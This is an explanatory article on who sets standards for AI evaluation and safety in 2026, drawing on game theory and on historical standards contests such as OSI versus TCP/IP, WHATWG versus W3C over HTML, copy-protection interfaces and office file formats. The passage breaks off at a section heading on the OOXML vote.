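# Competing standards for AI evaluation and safety, and who gets to set them

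## What standards are and how they come to be set

A standard is a documented rule or method for several parties to follow in common, whether or not a law requires it. Engineers have standards for screw threads and web pages, and international committees have been writing them for artificial intelligence (AI) since 2017. No single testing method is universally accepted for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, and in the second half of 2026 several bodies set out to supply one. On 3 August the White House said that it had finalised a voluntary testing framework, but it released neither the document nor its metrics (Wang, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*, 2026). On 15 September OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, said that it was working with its rivals Anthropic and Google on a standards body (The Straits Times,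 *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026). In October Britain's AI Security Institute published *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), in which it offered to help developers work out practices that could later inform formal standards. In November the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a draft, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), on measuring "uplift", the difference that AI help makes to what a person can do, and invited comments until 22 February. All of this is voluntary, so a developer could follow any of these methods or none.

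### Tests, rules for testing, and checks on the tester

Suppose a developer wants to know whether its new model would help an amateur break into a company's network. It assembles a hundred practice break-ins, each with a hidden string of text that proves the attacker got in, and counts how many the model completes. This fixed set of tasks, with its scoring rule, is a benchmark, and running the model on it under stated conditions is an evaluation. An evaluation can also be much looser, such as giving three security experts a week with the model and having them write up what they managed to do. The conditions can change the result substantially. The score can rise if the model gets a better harness (the software that gives it tools, memory and instructions during the test), more attempts, or has the safeguards that make it refuse switched off. CAISI, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation,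 said in May 2026 that developers often hand over models with reduced or removed safeguards for government testing.

A standard for this kind of test would fix the conditions, so that a score of forty per cent means the same thing whichever developer reports it. In an audit, someone later compares the developer's records with the standard or with the developer's own published policy. Certification is a formal statement, normally from an accredited body, that the product or the firm meets the standard. People confuse the three, which matters because the model in the example could complete ninety of the hundred break-ins and its developer could still be certified, if the standard only requires the developer to run the test and report the score.

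*Strategies for Harmonizing Fragmented AI Ethics Frameworks, Standards, and Regulations* (Schiff, 2026) distinguishes process-based standards, which set out what a firm must do, from outcome-based standards, which set a level that the system itself must reach. Auditors can verify a process more easily, but firms may comply only superficially. Outcome-based standards let firms choose their methods but tempt them to game the measure. Standards also differ in force. *Role of Standards* (2024), from the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, NTIA, explains that requirements contain "shall" and guidelines contain "should". It also warns that when a standard gives a way to measure a risk but no threshold, nobody downstream can assume that a compliant firm has managed the risk acceptably. This warning applies to most AI testing. The accounting firm PwC had told the agency that, without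 an accepted standard, the word "audit" does not convey how much work the auditor did or how much assurance the findings carry.

Principles are even less specific. In December 2026 King Charles and a group of technology companies published ten, including that AI should be safe, honest and transparent by design, according to Khaleej Times' *King Charles and tech giants set out principles for human-centred AI* (2026). It is hard to see how an auditor could show that a company had broken a principle this general. For AI agents, systems that carry out tasks in the real world with little supervision, experts such as Sayash Kapoor of the University of California, Berkeley, say there is no standard process for testing safety, according to 24-ore's *Qendra amerikane e sigurisë së inteligjencës artificiale do të raportojë*, an Albanian summary of Associated Press reporting.

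### Four routes to a standard

Bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) set formal standards. Their members are national standards bodies rather than firms. Experts draft a text, a committee revises it, and the national members vote, with one vote per country. A draft passes if at least two thirds of the participating committee members that vote are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes cast are against; abstentions do not count. Both organizations aim for consensus throughout, which they define as general agreement, though not necessarily unanimity, without sustained opposition on substantial issues by any important part of the interests concerned. The process must seek to take all views into account and reconcile conflicting arguments. A lone objector therefore cannot block a text indefinitely,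 but sustained opposition from an important interest might, and the committee's leaders have to judge which interests are important and which issues are substantial.

Setting standards takes time and money. NTIA reported that a standard usually takes about three years to go from proposal to publication, and calculated that buying the ISO/IEC and IEEE standards cited in the comments it received would cost over $1,700. Reading one draft on AI impact assessment required ISO/IEC membership or access through a national member. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *What will the role of standards be in AI governance?* (2023) points out that the people with the right expertise mostly work in industry already, so industry tends to fill the committees. In 2019, however, Cihon's *Standards for AI Governance* found that the leading AI laboratories that shared his concerns about AI risk were "conspicuously absent"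 from the work.

Firms that want a specification sooner can form a consortium and write it themselves. A well-known example is the World Wide Web Consortium, which publishes standards for web pages. The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional association with its own standards arm, has a broader membership than ISO and IEC. The Ada Lovelace Institute judged that in 2023 the IEEE was moving faster than those two bodies on some aspects of AI.

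A de facto standard is one that takes hold through market use, without a vote. PyTorch, a software library in which researchers build AI models, became standard because enough of them used it that others found it easier to do the same. Cihon gives PyTorch as an example and notes that the groups behind such standards have no experience monitoring or enforcing them globally.

Lastly, a government can write the standard into law. The US federal standard for children's car seats is more than 18,000 words long. The Ada Lovelace Institute points out that it specifies the temperature at which testers must wash the dummies' clothes (71 to 82 °C). Federal researchers also crash cars into walls, publish the data and use it to set national standards. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, contrasts this with AI, where the US government has relied on voluntary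 pledges.

These routes can lead to rival standards, and official backing does not guarantee that a standard will win. In the late 1970s ISO began work on Open Systems Interconnection (OSI), a complete family of protocols for linking computers of different makes. Governments supported it, and from August 1990 US federal agencies had to specify OSI when they bought new networks. By then many universities and companies were already running TCP/IP, which researchers had developed with US Defense Department money and which came with Berkeley's widely copied version of the Unix operating system. OSI products arrived late and were often expensive, while TCP/IP worked and connected its users to one another. The Internet Engineering Task Force, the open group of engineers who maintain the Internet's protocols, also made decisions differently. At its meeting in July 1992, during a dispute over whether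 to base the next Internet Protocol on an OSI design, David Clark of MIT told the engineers that they rejected kings, presidents and voting, and believed in "rough consensus and running code". Rough consensus means that a chair judges whether the group has properly dealt with the serious objections, rather than counting votes or giving each objector a veto. Running code means that a specification earns its standing from working programs, ideally written independently, that can exchange data with each other. In 1995 the US government dropped the requirement to buy OSI. The protocols that people already used had beaten the ones that governments endorsed, though the US government had also funded the development of TCP/IP.

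### Why some standards settle by themselves

Two small games with invented payoffs show much of how standards come to be set. In the compatibility game, firm A prefers standard X and firm B prefers standard Y, perhaps because each has already built products that way, but their products only work together if both firms choose the same standard. A's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | B chooses X | B chooses Y |
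|---|---|---|
| A chooses X | 3, 2 | 0, 0 |
| A chooses Y | 0, 0 | 2, 3 |

Once both firms are on X, B may wish they were on Y, but it will not switch alone, because that would cut its payoff from 2 to 0. The same is true of A on Y, so either standard, once both firms have adopted it, lasts without enforcement. Getting both firms to adopt the same standard is harder. If B thinks A will choose X with probability *p*, B expects 2*p* from X and 3(1 − *p*) from Y, so it chooses X once *p* passes 0.6. A modest lead is enough to win over the other side, which is why firms in these contests announce products early and sign up partners. Without a lead, the firms can end up on different standards. In the game's mixed equilibrium, where each firm randomises so that the other is indifferent, each chooses its own favourite 60 per cent of the time. Their choices then differ 52 per cent of the time, and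 each firm's average payoff is 1.2, less than the 2 that either would have had by accepting the other's standard at the start.

In the safety game, the standard limits harm, for instance by requiring an expensive test before release. Each firm that adopts it pays 2, and each adoption is worth 1.5 to every firm, including the adopter, because an accident at one developer would hurt them all.

| | B adopts | B does not adopt |
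|---|---|---|
| A adopts | 1, 1 | −0.5, 1.5 |
| A does not adopt | 1.5, −0.5 | 0, 0 |

Each firm would rather both adopt than neither. But whatever B does, A saves 2 and forgoes only 1.5 by staying out, so it is 0.5 better off not adopting. The same is true for B, even if A adopts first. Adding more firms does not solve the problem. With ten firms, each would gain 13 if all adopted, but any one of them could gain 13.5 by dropping out alone.

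A penalty of more than 0.5 for staying out would change the outcome, whether it comes from a fine, an insurer, a court or a big customer. Repeated play may also change it. If each firm stops adopting for good once the other has cheated, a cheat gains 0.5 once and loses 1 in every later round. Firms that care enough about those later rounds will keep adopting, provided they can see cheating when it happens, which audits help them do. A promise alone does less. On 9 November 2026 governments and seven companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, backed independent assessments of AI models, but the French presidency's communiqué contained no timetable or sanctions, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026). That leaves the payoffs about the same, apart from any embarrassment a firm would suffer for breaking its word.

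Many real standards combine features of both games. Yoo (2026), in *The Role of Standards in Enabling the AI Stack*, argues for treating AI standards primarily as infrastructure. Most AI systems now involve a chain of several parties (data suppliers, model developers, firms that adapt models, and firms that deploy them), and standards let each party know what it will receive and what it is responsible for. He expects that making this chain work should also reduce many of the risks as a side effect. This is plausible where the customer bears the harm, since a hospital with a faulty diagnostic model will go back to its supplier. It is less plausible in the break-in example, where the victim had no part in the sale. Cihon thought market forces were too weak to spread standards for fundamental research and other practices far removed from any transaction.

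Even where compatibility is all that matters, the better standard can lose. Joseph Farrell and Garth Saloner showed in 1985 how an industry can stay on an inferior standard, which they called excess inertia. If all the firms prefer the new standard and know that the others do too, they switch. If each is unsure about the others, they may all prefer the new standard but keep waiting, for fear of switching alone. Communication helps when the firms' preferences coincide, but it can make the problem worse when they differ. In a 1986 paper, Farrell and Saloner examined the installed base, meaning the users and equipment already committed to the incumbent standard. The first users to leave it bear most of the burden, because for a while they are compatible with hardly anyone. Newcomers can also make the opposite error, adopting a new technology too quickly and leaving existing users stuck with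 the old one.

In a 1994 paper on tactics, Stanley Besen and Farrell added that rivals do not always want a common standard. Each may prefer to fight for the whole market, or a dominant firm may want to keep a smaller imitator incompatible. Where both sides want agreement and differ only over its terms, as in the compatibility table, they can commit early or offer concessions such as cheap licences and hybrid designs. AI benchmarks also have an installed base, made up of past scores, and a developer that drops an old test for a better one can no longer compare its new models with every earlier one.

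### When a law borrows a private standard

Legislators seldom want to write test procedures, so they may refer to a standard written by a private body instead. The Ada Lovelace Institute distinguishes two ways of doing this. The law may make the standard binding, or it may count following the standard as one way to meet a legal requirement. In the second case, firms that don't follow the standard must show by other means that they meet the requirement. The European Union's harmonised standards work roughly this way. A standard can also acquire legal weight even if no law refers to it, for instance when a court uses it to judge whether someone acted reasonably or when a government buyer requires it.

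When a law borrows a voluntary standard, the committee's technical choices gain legal force. If a law forbids the release of any model that completes one of the hundred break-ins in a "recognised" test, the committee has to decide how many attempts the model gets at each. A model that succeeds at a task once in fifty tries will fail every attempt about 82 per cent of the time if it gets ten attempts, and about 13 per cent of the time if it gets a hundred. While the standard was voluntary, the number of attempts was a question for statisticians. Under the law, committee members who hold no public office determine, by setting that number, which products a company may sell and how much danger everyone else has to live with.

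Schiff describes the result as a shift of responsibility from publicly accountable legislators to relatively opaque, sometimes captured, technical bodies. He grants that legislators lack the time and expertise to do the work themselves. The technical bodies are often reluctant to take it on, and NTIA doubted that they were equipped to settle disputes about values. Some of those disputes are over words that seem uncontroversial. The European Commission's request for AI standards called for "representative" datasets, and the Ada Lovelace Institute asked whether that is a mathematical, legal or moral property. Yoo wants standards to state acceptable levels of risk and to measure them against what happens without AI, not against zero. That is reasonable, but somebody still has to choose the level. The Ada Lovelace Institute compares AI standards with medical ones, which also involve hard value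 judgements. Medicine also has courts, expert witnesses and drug regulators, so following the standard does not by itself excuse a doctor who causes harm.

Legislators who want to borrow an existing AI standard have many to choose from. Schiff analysed 517 entries in the AI Standards Hub, a database at Britain's Alan Turing Institute, and found that ISO/IEC, IEEE and the International Telecommunication Union each accounted for more than 50. The number of distinct standards is lower, because the database lists some successive versions separately. Many of the AI standards overlap, unlike the standards in a laptop, which mostly cover different parts of the machine. One study that Schiff cites found over 250 technical standards in a single laptop, so a large number alone is not a sign of trouble. Schiff attributes some of the overlap to poor coordination and some to strategic behaviour, with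 organisations competing to write the rules. Yet in 2024 NTIA complained of a shortage of consensus standards for evaluating AI systems, and thought it might be worst for foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which other products run.

### The main actors

- OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind build frontier models, test them before release and publish their own safety frameworks, which state what dangerous capabilities they look for and what they will do on finding them. Meta, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI also develop advanced models.
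- The Standards Authority for Frontier AI is the body that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning, on the model of the US brokerage industry's self-regulator, according to Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*.
- CAISI, inside NIST, tests advanced models for the US government, though nobody is legally obliged to listen to it, as Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts it. In autumn 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.
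- The Super Intelligence Force, a White House group, has 120 days to recommend a federal response to advanced AI, according to TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new 'Super Intelligence Force'*. Both names follow an executive order that replaced "AI" with "SI" in official American usage.
- The AI Security Institute (AISI) is CAISI's larger British counterpart, and likewise has no direct regulatory powers.
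- The European Commission requests standards to support the EU's AI Act, and two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, write them.
- SC 42 is the joint ISO and IEC subcommittee on AI.
- METR and Apollo Research are third-party evaluators, organisations outside both government and the developers that test models or check safety claims.
- Epoch AI and the ARC Prize Foundation run benchmarks on which developers compete.

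## HTML: browser makers against the World Wide Web Consortium

HTML is the language used to write web pages. Its tags mark parts of a page, such as headings, links and forms, so that a browser can display them. Tim Berners-Lee, who invented the web, founded the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) in 1994 to keep the web's technologies common to everyone. Companies, universities and other organisations pay to be members. The contest over HTML, like the one between OSI and the Internet protocols, was between a recognised standards body and the people who wrote the software. This time the standards body already controlled the standard in use, but it lost control of HTML while trying to replace it.

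### A clean break that browsers declined

W3C released HTML 4.0 in December 1997 and closed its HTML working group, according to a timeline from W3C (1999). A workshop the following May led to a new group, which set out to rebuild the language on XML, a stricter general-purpose format. HTML and XML differ most in how they treat mistakes. If an author forgets to close a tag in HTML, the browser infers where it should have been closed and shows the page anyway. A program reading XML has to stop at the first error of this kind. If a browser treats a page as XML, one stray character in a reader's comment can therefore replace the whole article with an error message.

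XHTML 1.0, which W3C completed in 2000, mostly restated HTML 4 in XML. XHTML 2, first drafted in 2002, changed the language itself. For example, it replaced HTML's forms with a separate language called XForms, and its designers did not intend it to be compatible with earlier versions. They reasonably wanted a more regular language that phones and other software could process without having to guess, as browsers did, what faulty markup meant. But Internet Explorer, the browser most people used, could not display pages labelled as XHTML, so most authors who adopted XHTML labelled their pages as ordinary HTML. *An Unofficial Q&A about the Discontinuation of the XHTML2 WG*, by a paid contributor to the rival HTML5, calls this the "marketing" kind of XHTML. Browsers still guessed at the meaning of faulty markup in these pages, and the authors never learned of their mistakes.

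No browser maker had much reason to be the first to stop guessing what faulty HTML meant. Pages that used to work would fail, and users would blame the browser and switch to another.

In June 2004 W3C held a workshop on web applications at Adobe's offices in San Jose. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, and Opera, another browser maker, jointly proposed extending HTML in ways that would keep old pages working. Their paper warned of a rising threat from single-vendor solutions, as SitePoint reported at the time. Ian Hickson, then at Opera, asked for a straw poll. The summary by W3C (2004) gives these results for the main questions:

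| Should W3C... | Yes | No |
|---|---|---|
| combine its existing formats, mainly for mobile devices? | 19 | 0 |
| charter a group to study web applications and plan the work? | 23 | 2 |
| extend HTML, the style language CSS and the DOM for mid-level web applications? | 8 | 11 |
| extend only HTML and CSS for them? | 8 | 14 |

The Document Object Model (DOM) is the structure through which scripts read and change a page. Hickson's proposal lost two polls, one on each version, so some accounts give the vote as 8 to 11 and others as 8 to 14. The polls were not binding, but W3C said it did not intend to put any resources into the idea beyond the work of existing groups.

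According to Hickson's account, excerpted in W3C's *2004WebAppsWorkshop/reactions*, every browser maker present favoured some variant of the proposal, but the other members easily outnumbered them. He also noted that the day's only sustained spontaneous applause came when someone suggested dropping HTML and Internet Explorer 6 from the roadmap. Ian Bicking, in *Is W3C a loving mother?*, quotes Hickson's report that W3C had decided six years earlier that HTML was dead. The majority's vote was consistent with that long-standing plan, but the majority had no way to make browsers carry it out.

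The browser makers announced their own group, the Web Hypertext Application Technology Working Group (WHATWG), on 4 June, two days after the workshop ended. The announcement followed several months of work by private e-mail, according to WHATWG's *WHAT open mailing list announcement* (2004), so the poll can't have been the only cause. The group's first members came mainly from Mozilla, Opera and Apple. Anyone could join the mailing list, but membership, which meant a seat on the steering committee, was by invitation. At this point the group still planned to submit its results to a standards organisation.

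Much of the group's work dealt with broken markup, which browsers had been handling by guesswork. Hickson had complained that nobody had ever written a web specification in enough detail, and the new drafts set out, step by step, what a browser should do with such markup. Browsers could then recover from the same mistake in the same way, and engineers could build a new browser that displayed old pages without first studying how Internet Explorer handled them.

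### One specification, then two, then one

By October 2006 XHTML 2 was still a draft that no major browser had implemented, according to a history of HTML5 from O'Reilly. That month Berners-Lee, W3C's director, conceded that HTML had to evolve incrementally and that trying to move everyone to XML at once had not worked. He wrote that page authors had not moved "largely because the browsers didn't complain". The blog article *Reinventing HTML* quotes the passage, praises his honesty and calls the passage a huge admission of failure. Relations with the browser makers were already poor. In August, Maciej Stachowiak of Apple had suggested on the mailing list for a W3C graphics format that browser makers stop taking part and decide among themselves what to implement. W3C's *Reinventing HTML* follow-up post repeats his remark.

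In March 2007, W3C chartered a new HTML group that worked in public and admitted non-members. The group took WHATWG's draft as its starting point and Hickson, by then at Google, as an editor. In return, W3C offered a patent policy, which WHATWG lacked, that obliged companies in a working group to license their essential patents free of charge. Chris Wilson of Microsoft, who helped set up the new group, had insisted in an exchange on a Microsoft-hosted blog that a company that might face infringement suits could not treat patents lightly.

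W3C ran this group alongside the XHTML 2 group for two years. In July 2009, when XHTML 2 had reached its eighth public draft, W3C said it would let the XHTML 2 group's charter expire at the end of the year and move staff to HTML. W3C's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ) about the future of XHTML* (2009) explained that the community needed a clear signal.

The two organisations now shared a text but disagreed about its purpose. In January 2011 WHATWG dropped version numbers and declared HTML a "living standard", which its editor would keep changing as browsers changed. W3C wanted to finish a fixed HTML5. Companies can attach patent promises to a fixed text, and buyers can put it in contracts. A commenter quoted by LWN wondered how anyone could build a test suite for a document that kept changing. From 2012 separate editors worked on separate copies, and W3C published its HTML5 as a Recommendation,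 its name for a finished standard, in October 2014.

Browser engineers mostly kept to the WHATWG copy. When W3C published another version of its own, WHATWG's editors wrote that the HTML community had "soundly ignored" it, in a statement posted by one of them (van Kesteren, 2016). The editors had a stake in the dispute, but nobody has pointed to a browser that followed the W3C text where the two conflicted. In December 2017 WHATWG gained a patent policy and a formal steering group, which removed the main reason for a cautious company to prefer W3C. In April 2018 the four big browser makers jointly opposed a new W3C version of the DOM, according to a ZDNet report excerpted in *Browser Vendors Win War With W3C* (2019).

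W3C and WHATWG reached a settlement on 28 May 2019. Under the memorandum published by W3C (2019), WHATWG develops HTML and the DOM, and W3C stops publishing its own versions. About every six months WHATWG issues a snapshot, which W3C may endorse as a Recommendation. W3C members who object to something first try to persuade the WHATWG editors, then go to the WHATWG steering group. They may then seek advice from W3C's technical architecture group before taking the matter to the W3C Director. If the Director agrees with them, W3C can withhold its endorsement. If all negotiation fails, W3C can publish a version with differences, and WHATWG can then end the agreement. Nearly all of this is a statement of intent with no legal force, and either side can leave on nine months' notice.

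W3C therefore kept the right to repeat an approach that had already failed. A commenter on W3C's announcement said W3C was being "subjugated". W3C replied that it would keep an active role in HTML and would not endorse a specification that its community rejected. Two years later, it handed over six more specifications, including Web IDL, the notation used to describe programming interfaces in other web standards (W3C, 2021).

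### How WHATWG decides

Anyone who wants a change to HTML, such as a new kind of date picker, can describe the problem in WHATWG's public repository without paying a fee or belonging to a company. They can also write the new text if they sign an agreement covering patents. Only the specification's editor, or a deputy the editor appoints, can add that text to the standard. The editor is supposed to resolve substantive objections first, using judgement rather than counting votes.

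Her main difficulty will be getting support from implementers, the organisations that build browser engines (the components that turn HTML into a working page). An addition needs the support of at least two. Their support doesn't bind them to build anything, though the rules strongly recommend that it amount to "we would like to implement this soon" rather than mild approval. She also needs tests, and someone has to file a request with each engine's developers. In *Working mode*, Van Kesteren calls the requirements for tests and implementer support the biggest change since 2004, meant to keep the group from revisiting its decisions.

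An objection from an implementer weighs more than one from anybody else. WHATWG's working rules strongly recommend, but do not require, that a change have no strong objections from implementers. The checklist for a proposed change, however, asks for at least two interested implementers "and none opposed". An editor who overrides Apple, for example, can expect that iPhones will not support the feature and that most developers will therefore avoid it.

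If the editor rejects the date picker, the developer can ask for a second look and then appeal to the steering group, provided she has signed the participation agreement. WHATWG's *Workstream Policy* gives that group sole discretion over the appeal and lets it override or dismiss the editor. Its members are Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla. WHATWG's *Steering Group Agreement* (2017) limits membership to organisations that develop a core browser engine and distribute it widely, and the existing members must admit any new one unanimously. They settle most other matters by consensus, which can be tacit if nobody sustains a substantive objection. Any member can ask for a vote, in which a proposal needs a two-thirds majority, or three of the four members.

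In 2020 Microsoft moved its Edge browser onto Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's Chrome, which left the four members with three major engines: Google's, Apple's and Mozilla's. If each engine counts once, Google needs the support of either Apple or Mozilla to get a proposal into the standard, so the two can block it together. People still argue over how to count engines. In a W3C group on text editing, Wilm (2026) rejected a complaint that implementers showed too little interest. He wrote that Google seldom came to the meetings but Microsoft did, and he assumed that Microsoft's attendance covered the engine the two companies share.

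These rules follow from the position W3C was in with XHTML 2. W3C can't fine a browser maker or stop it shipping a product. Its specifications work because web authors expect browsers to follow them, and an author who uses a feature that no browser supports gets a broken page. Van Kesteren wrote that without interoperability "we're writing fiction". This resembles the Internet engineers' preference for running code, except that for HTML very few organisations own the code that counts. A browser maker can also ship a feature without the agreement that WHATWG would require. Chrome lets web pages communicate with USB devices, a feature that Apple and Mozilla have declined to support for security and privacy reasons. Some sites depend on it and tell visitors to use Chrome.

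### Video without a required format

Relying on vendor consensus fails when vendors disagree, as they did over video. HTML5 introduced a video element so that pages could play video without a plug-in such as Adobe's Flash. The element needed a codec, a method of compressing video and decompressing it for playback. An early draft included a recommendation that browsers support Ogg Theora, a royalty-free codec. Nokia and Apple objected, and in December 2007 Hickson removed the recommendation while the search for a codec continued.

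In June 2009 he told the WHATWG mailing list that he had given up, because there was no suitable codec that every vendor was willing to ship. He listed their positions. Apple would not support Theora, citing a lack of hardware support and the risk of unknown patents. Opera refused the main alternative, H.264, because of the cost of its patent licences, and Mozilla refused it because a licence would not cover others who redistributed Firefox's code. Google supported both in Chrome but doubted that Theora compressed well enough for YouTube. Microsoft had not said whether it would support the video element at all.

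Hickson removed the codec requirement from the specification and left the choice to the market. Some browsers would have ignored the requirement whichever codec he chose, and web authors would have had an inaccurate account of what their readers could watch. For several years, careful publishers encoded each film twice. Google bought another codec, VP8, and released it royalty-free in 2010, but Apple did not adopt it. H.264 spread anyway, because phones had chips that decoded it. Mozilla gave way in 2012 and began to use the H.264 decoders already on its users' devices. In 2013, Cisco offered a free H.264 module and agreed to pay the licence fees. H.264 became a de facto standard, though the HTML specification still lets browsers support whatever codecs they like.

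As in the compatibility game, every vendor wanted a common codec, but Mozilla could not simply accept Apple's choice and take the smaller payoff, because the patent licence was incompatible with the way it distributed software. Cisco's payment was a concession of the kind Besen and Farrell described, though Cisco does not make a major browser. The Internet Engineering Task Force had the same dispute over video calls between browsers and settled it in 2014 by requiring browsers to support both VP8 and H.264.

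### Copy protection: the vendors agreed

In February 2012 employees of Google, Microsoft and Netflix proposed Encrypted Media Extensions (EME), an interface for playing copy-protected video. When a viewer presses play, the page's script passes the encrypted film to the browser, which passes it to a component called a content decryption module. The module produces a request for a key, the script sends the request to the film company's licence server, and the module decrypts the film with the key the server returns. EME standardises the messages between the page and the module. The module's code stays secret, and its owner decides which browsers may include it.

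Hickson called the proposal unethical. W3C took it up anyway, and in 2013 its management ruled that content protection was within the HTML group's scope. Supporters argued that viewers were already watching protected films through plug-ins with poor security, and that without an interface in the browser the film companies would move to separate apps. Mozilla disliked EME but announced in 2014 that it would support it, since Firefox users who couldn't watch films would switch browsers. All the major browsers had shipped EME before W3C finished the standard.

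The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital-rights group that had joined W3C in 2013, led the opposition. Its main concern was a US law that forbids people to bypass copy protection, in many cases even for an otherwise lawful purpose. Researchers could be sued for examining a decryption module for security flaws, as could anyone who altered a video player to help viewers with disabilities. As a compromise, EFF proposed that W3C could publish EME if its members promised not to use that law against people who had broken no other law. The members did not agree on such a promise, and in July 2017 the Director approved EME without one. EFF then forced the first appeal vote in W3C's history.

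The members upheld the decision by 108 votes to 57, with 20 abstentions; a simple majority was enough. W3C published the Recommendation on 18 September 2017, and EFF resigned the same day. Excluding abstentions, 65 per cent voted in favour and 35 per cent against, which would have failed both of ISO's voting tests. The comparison is loose, because W3C's voters are individual organisations. But it is hard to call the result consensus in ISO's sense, given the size of the opposition and that the main objection remained unanswered.

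Browsers would have kept EME even if W3C had rejected it. W3C could still affect the terms, and EFF complained that it gave its approval without obtaining any. The promise would have required little engineering from browser makers, but it would have limited what they and the film companies could do in court. The people it would have protected, such as security researchers, had less leverage because they did not control a browser. The dispute took place at W3C rather than over WHATWG's living standard, and outsiders lost even though W3C's rules gave them a vote. W3C's attempt at a Do Not Track signal would also meet resistance from companies that had to bear the cost of complying.

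### Practice or control

For most of HTML, there is a strong case that WHATWG brought standards back into line with practice. XHTML 2 had official backing, a working group and eight drafts, but it never reached ordinary users. WHATWG wrote down how browsers should handle existing pages, and web authors today can expect a form or a video element to work much the same in all three engines. Browser makers also have good reasons to care about most of the questions HTML raises, because a browser that displays pages badly loses users.

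Critics of the arrangement focus on who can reject proposals, and many of the complaints began with the editor, Hickson. *Operation convergence* (2013) lists four elements and attributes over which he "put his foot down", among them *time*, which he removed in 2011 and later restored after protests. The formal appeals introduced in 2017 made the editor more accountable, but to four companies, whose representatives owe no duty to the people who write or read web pages. Web authors, disabled users and small browser makers can argue their case in public, but if none of the four companies takes it up, they have no further appeal within WHATWG.

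Both descriptions are accurate, but the second is a weaker objection to WHATWG than it first appears. The browser makers could already refuse to implement W3C's decisions, and the steering group formalized this power, which they had long exercised. They would keep it even if W3C regained authority over the text. Removing it would require more independent engines, a law, or a customer the browser makers could not risk losing.

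Outsiders have occasionally influenced the standard by writing browser code themselves. In 2012 web developers in a W3C community group wanted a *picture* element, which would let a page send smaller images to phones. Hickson instead added *srcset*, an attribute based on a proposal from an Apple employee, and many of the developers felt dismissed. Yoav Weiss, one of them, raised money from other developers in 2014 and wrote support for *picture* into Chromium. Google's engineers accepted it, Chrome shipped it that autumn, and the HTML standard now contains both *picture* and *srcset*.

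## Office documents: OpenDocument and Office Open XML

A word-processor file records the text along with its margins, bold type and footnote positions, and a file format is the set of rules for recording them. Until 2007, Microsoft Word saved its files in a binary format, .doc, and Microsoft had not made a full description of it freely available. Rival programs opened these files by imitating Word, much as new browsers had to imitate Internet Explorer's handling of faulty pages, and they sometimes got the tables or page breaks wrong. Most offices used Word, so they seldom noticed these errors.

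Governments had more reason to worry because they keep land records and court papers for decades, and a citizen who has to fill in a form may not own Word. In September 2005 Massachusetts told its executive agencies to save new documents in OpenDocument (ODF) from January 2007. ODF was based on the file format of OpenOffice, a free office suite backed by Sun Microsystems. OASIS, an industry consortium, had approved it that May. Word could not save in ODF, so the policy threatened Microsoft's sales. Disability groups objected because blind employees' screen readers worked much better with Word than with its rivals.

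ISO and IEC approved ODF in May 2006, with no votes against, and published it that November. A government that required an international standard could now adopt OpenOffice but, strictly speaking, not Word. This was a serious commercial problem for Microsoft because ISO/IEC standards often gain legal force in participating countries, as Directions on Microsoft (2007) noted.

Microsoft had already given some 2,000 pages describing its new format, Office Open XML (OOXML), to Ecma International, an industry association in Geneva. Two Microsoft employees chaired the Ecma committee. Its task was to produce a standard fully compatible with Microsoft's format, so it had little room to redesign it. The text grew to about 6,000 pages, and Ecma approved it in December 2006, with only IBM voting against.

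### The fast track

JTC 1, the joint ISO and IEC committee on information technology, lets certain outside bodies submit a finished standard, which avoids years of drafting in committee. The steps below, with their dates for OOXML, come from a 2008 memo by the heads of ISO and IEC, reproduced in Groklaw's *OOXML Appeals* (2008).

1. The outside body submits its standard. Ecma did so on 20 December 2006.
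2. National standards bodies have 30 days to report contradictions with existing standards. Twenty replied. ISO and IEC staff concluded that only the national bodies themselves could settle these points, and went ahead with the ballot.
3. For five months every ISO and IEC member country can vote and attach comments. This ballot closed on 2 September 2007.
4. If the draft fails, delegates meet to agree changes in response to the comments. They met in Geneva from 25 to 29 February 2008.
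5. Countries have another 30 days to change their votes, in this case until 29 March.
6. Participating members have two months to appeal.

Reading the whole draft during the ballot would have meant covering about 40 pages a day. The national bodies submitted 3,500 comments. NIST listed some of the American ones: the draft left key terms undefined, still referred to proprietary information, and did not fully support US accessibility rules.

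A fast-track draft must pass ISO's two usual tests, which don't count abstentions. The first set of percentages below comes from Cover Pages' *Ballot Close on ISO/IEC DIS 29500* (2007), a copy of ISO's announcement, and the second comes from ISO (2008).

| Test | September 2007 | March 2008 |
|---|---|---|
| Participating members in favour (at least 66.7%) | 17 of 32, or 53% | 24 of 32, or 75% |
| All votes against (at most 25%) | 18 of 69, or 26% | 10 of 71, or 14% |
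| Result | failed both | passed both |

The first test requires at least two yes votes for every no vote, and the second requires at least three. In September 2007 the draft failed the second test by a single vote. If one of the 18 opponents had abstained, exactly a quarter of the votes would have been against, which the rules allow. The draft failed the first test by much more, getting 17 yes votes when the 15 no votes meant it needed 30.

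This arithmetic makes an opponent's abstention surprisingly valuable. When a participating member moves from no to abstention, the draft needs two fewer yes votes, whereas a move from abstention to yes adds only one. The country list in BetaNews' *ISO certifies MS Office Open XML, just barely, with 75% approval* (2008) shows which votes changed. Seven participating members went from no to yes: Britain, the Czech Republic, Denmark, Ireland, Japan, Norway and South Korea. Finland, Slovenia, and Trinidad and Tobago went from abstention to yes, and France from no to abstention. Kenya and Turkey went from yes to abstention, and Venezuela from yes to no. If three of the seven countries that went from no to yes had still voted no, the draft would have failed with 21 votes out of 32.

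### Who turned up to vote

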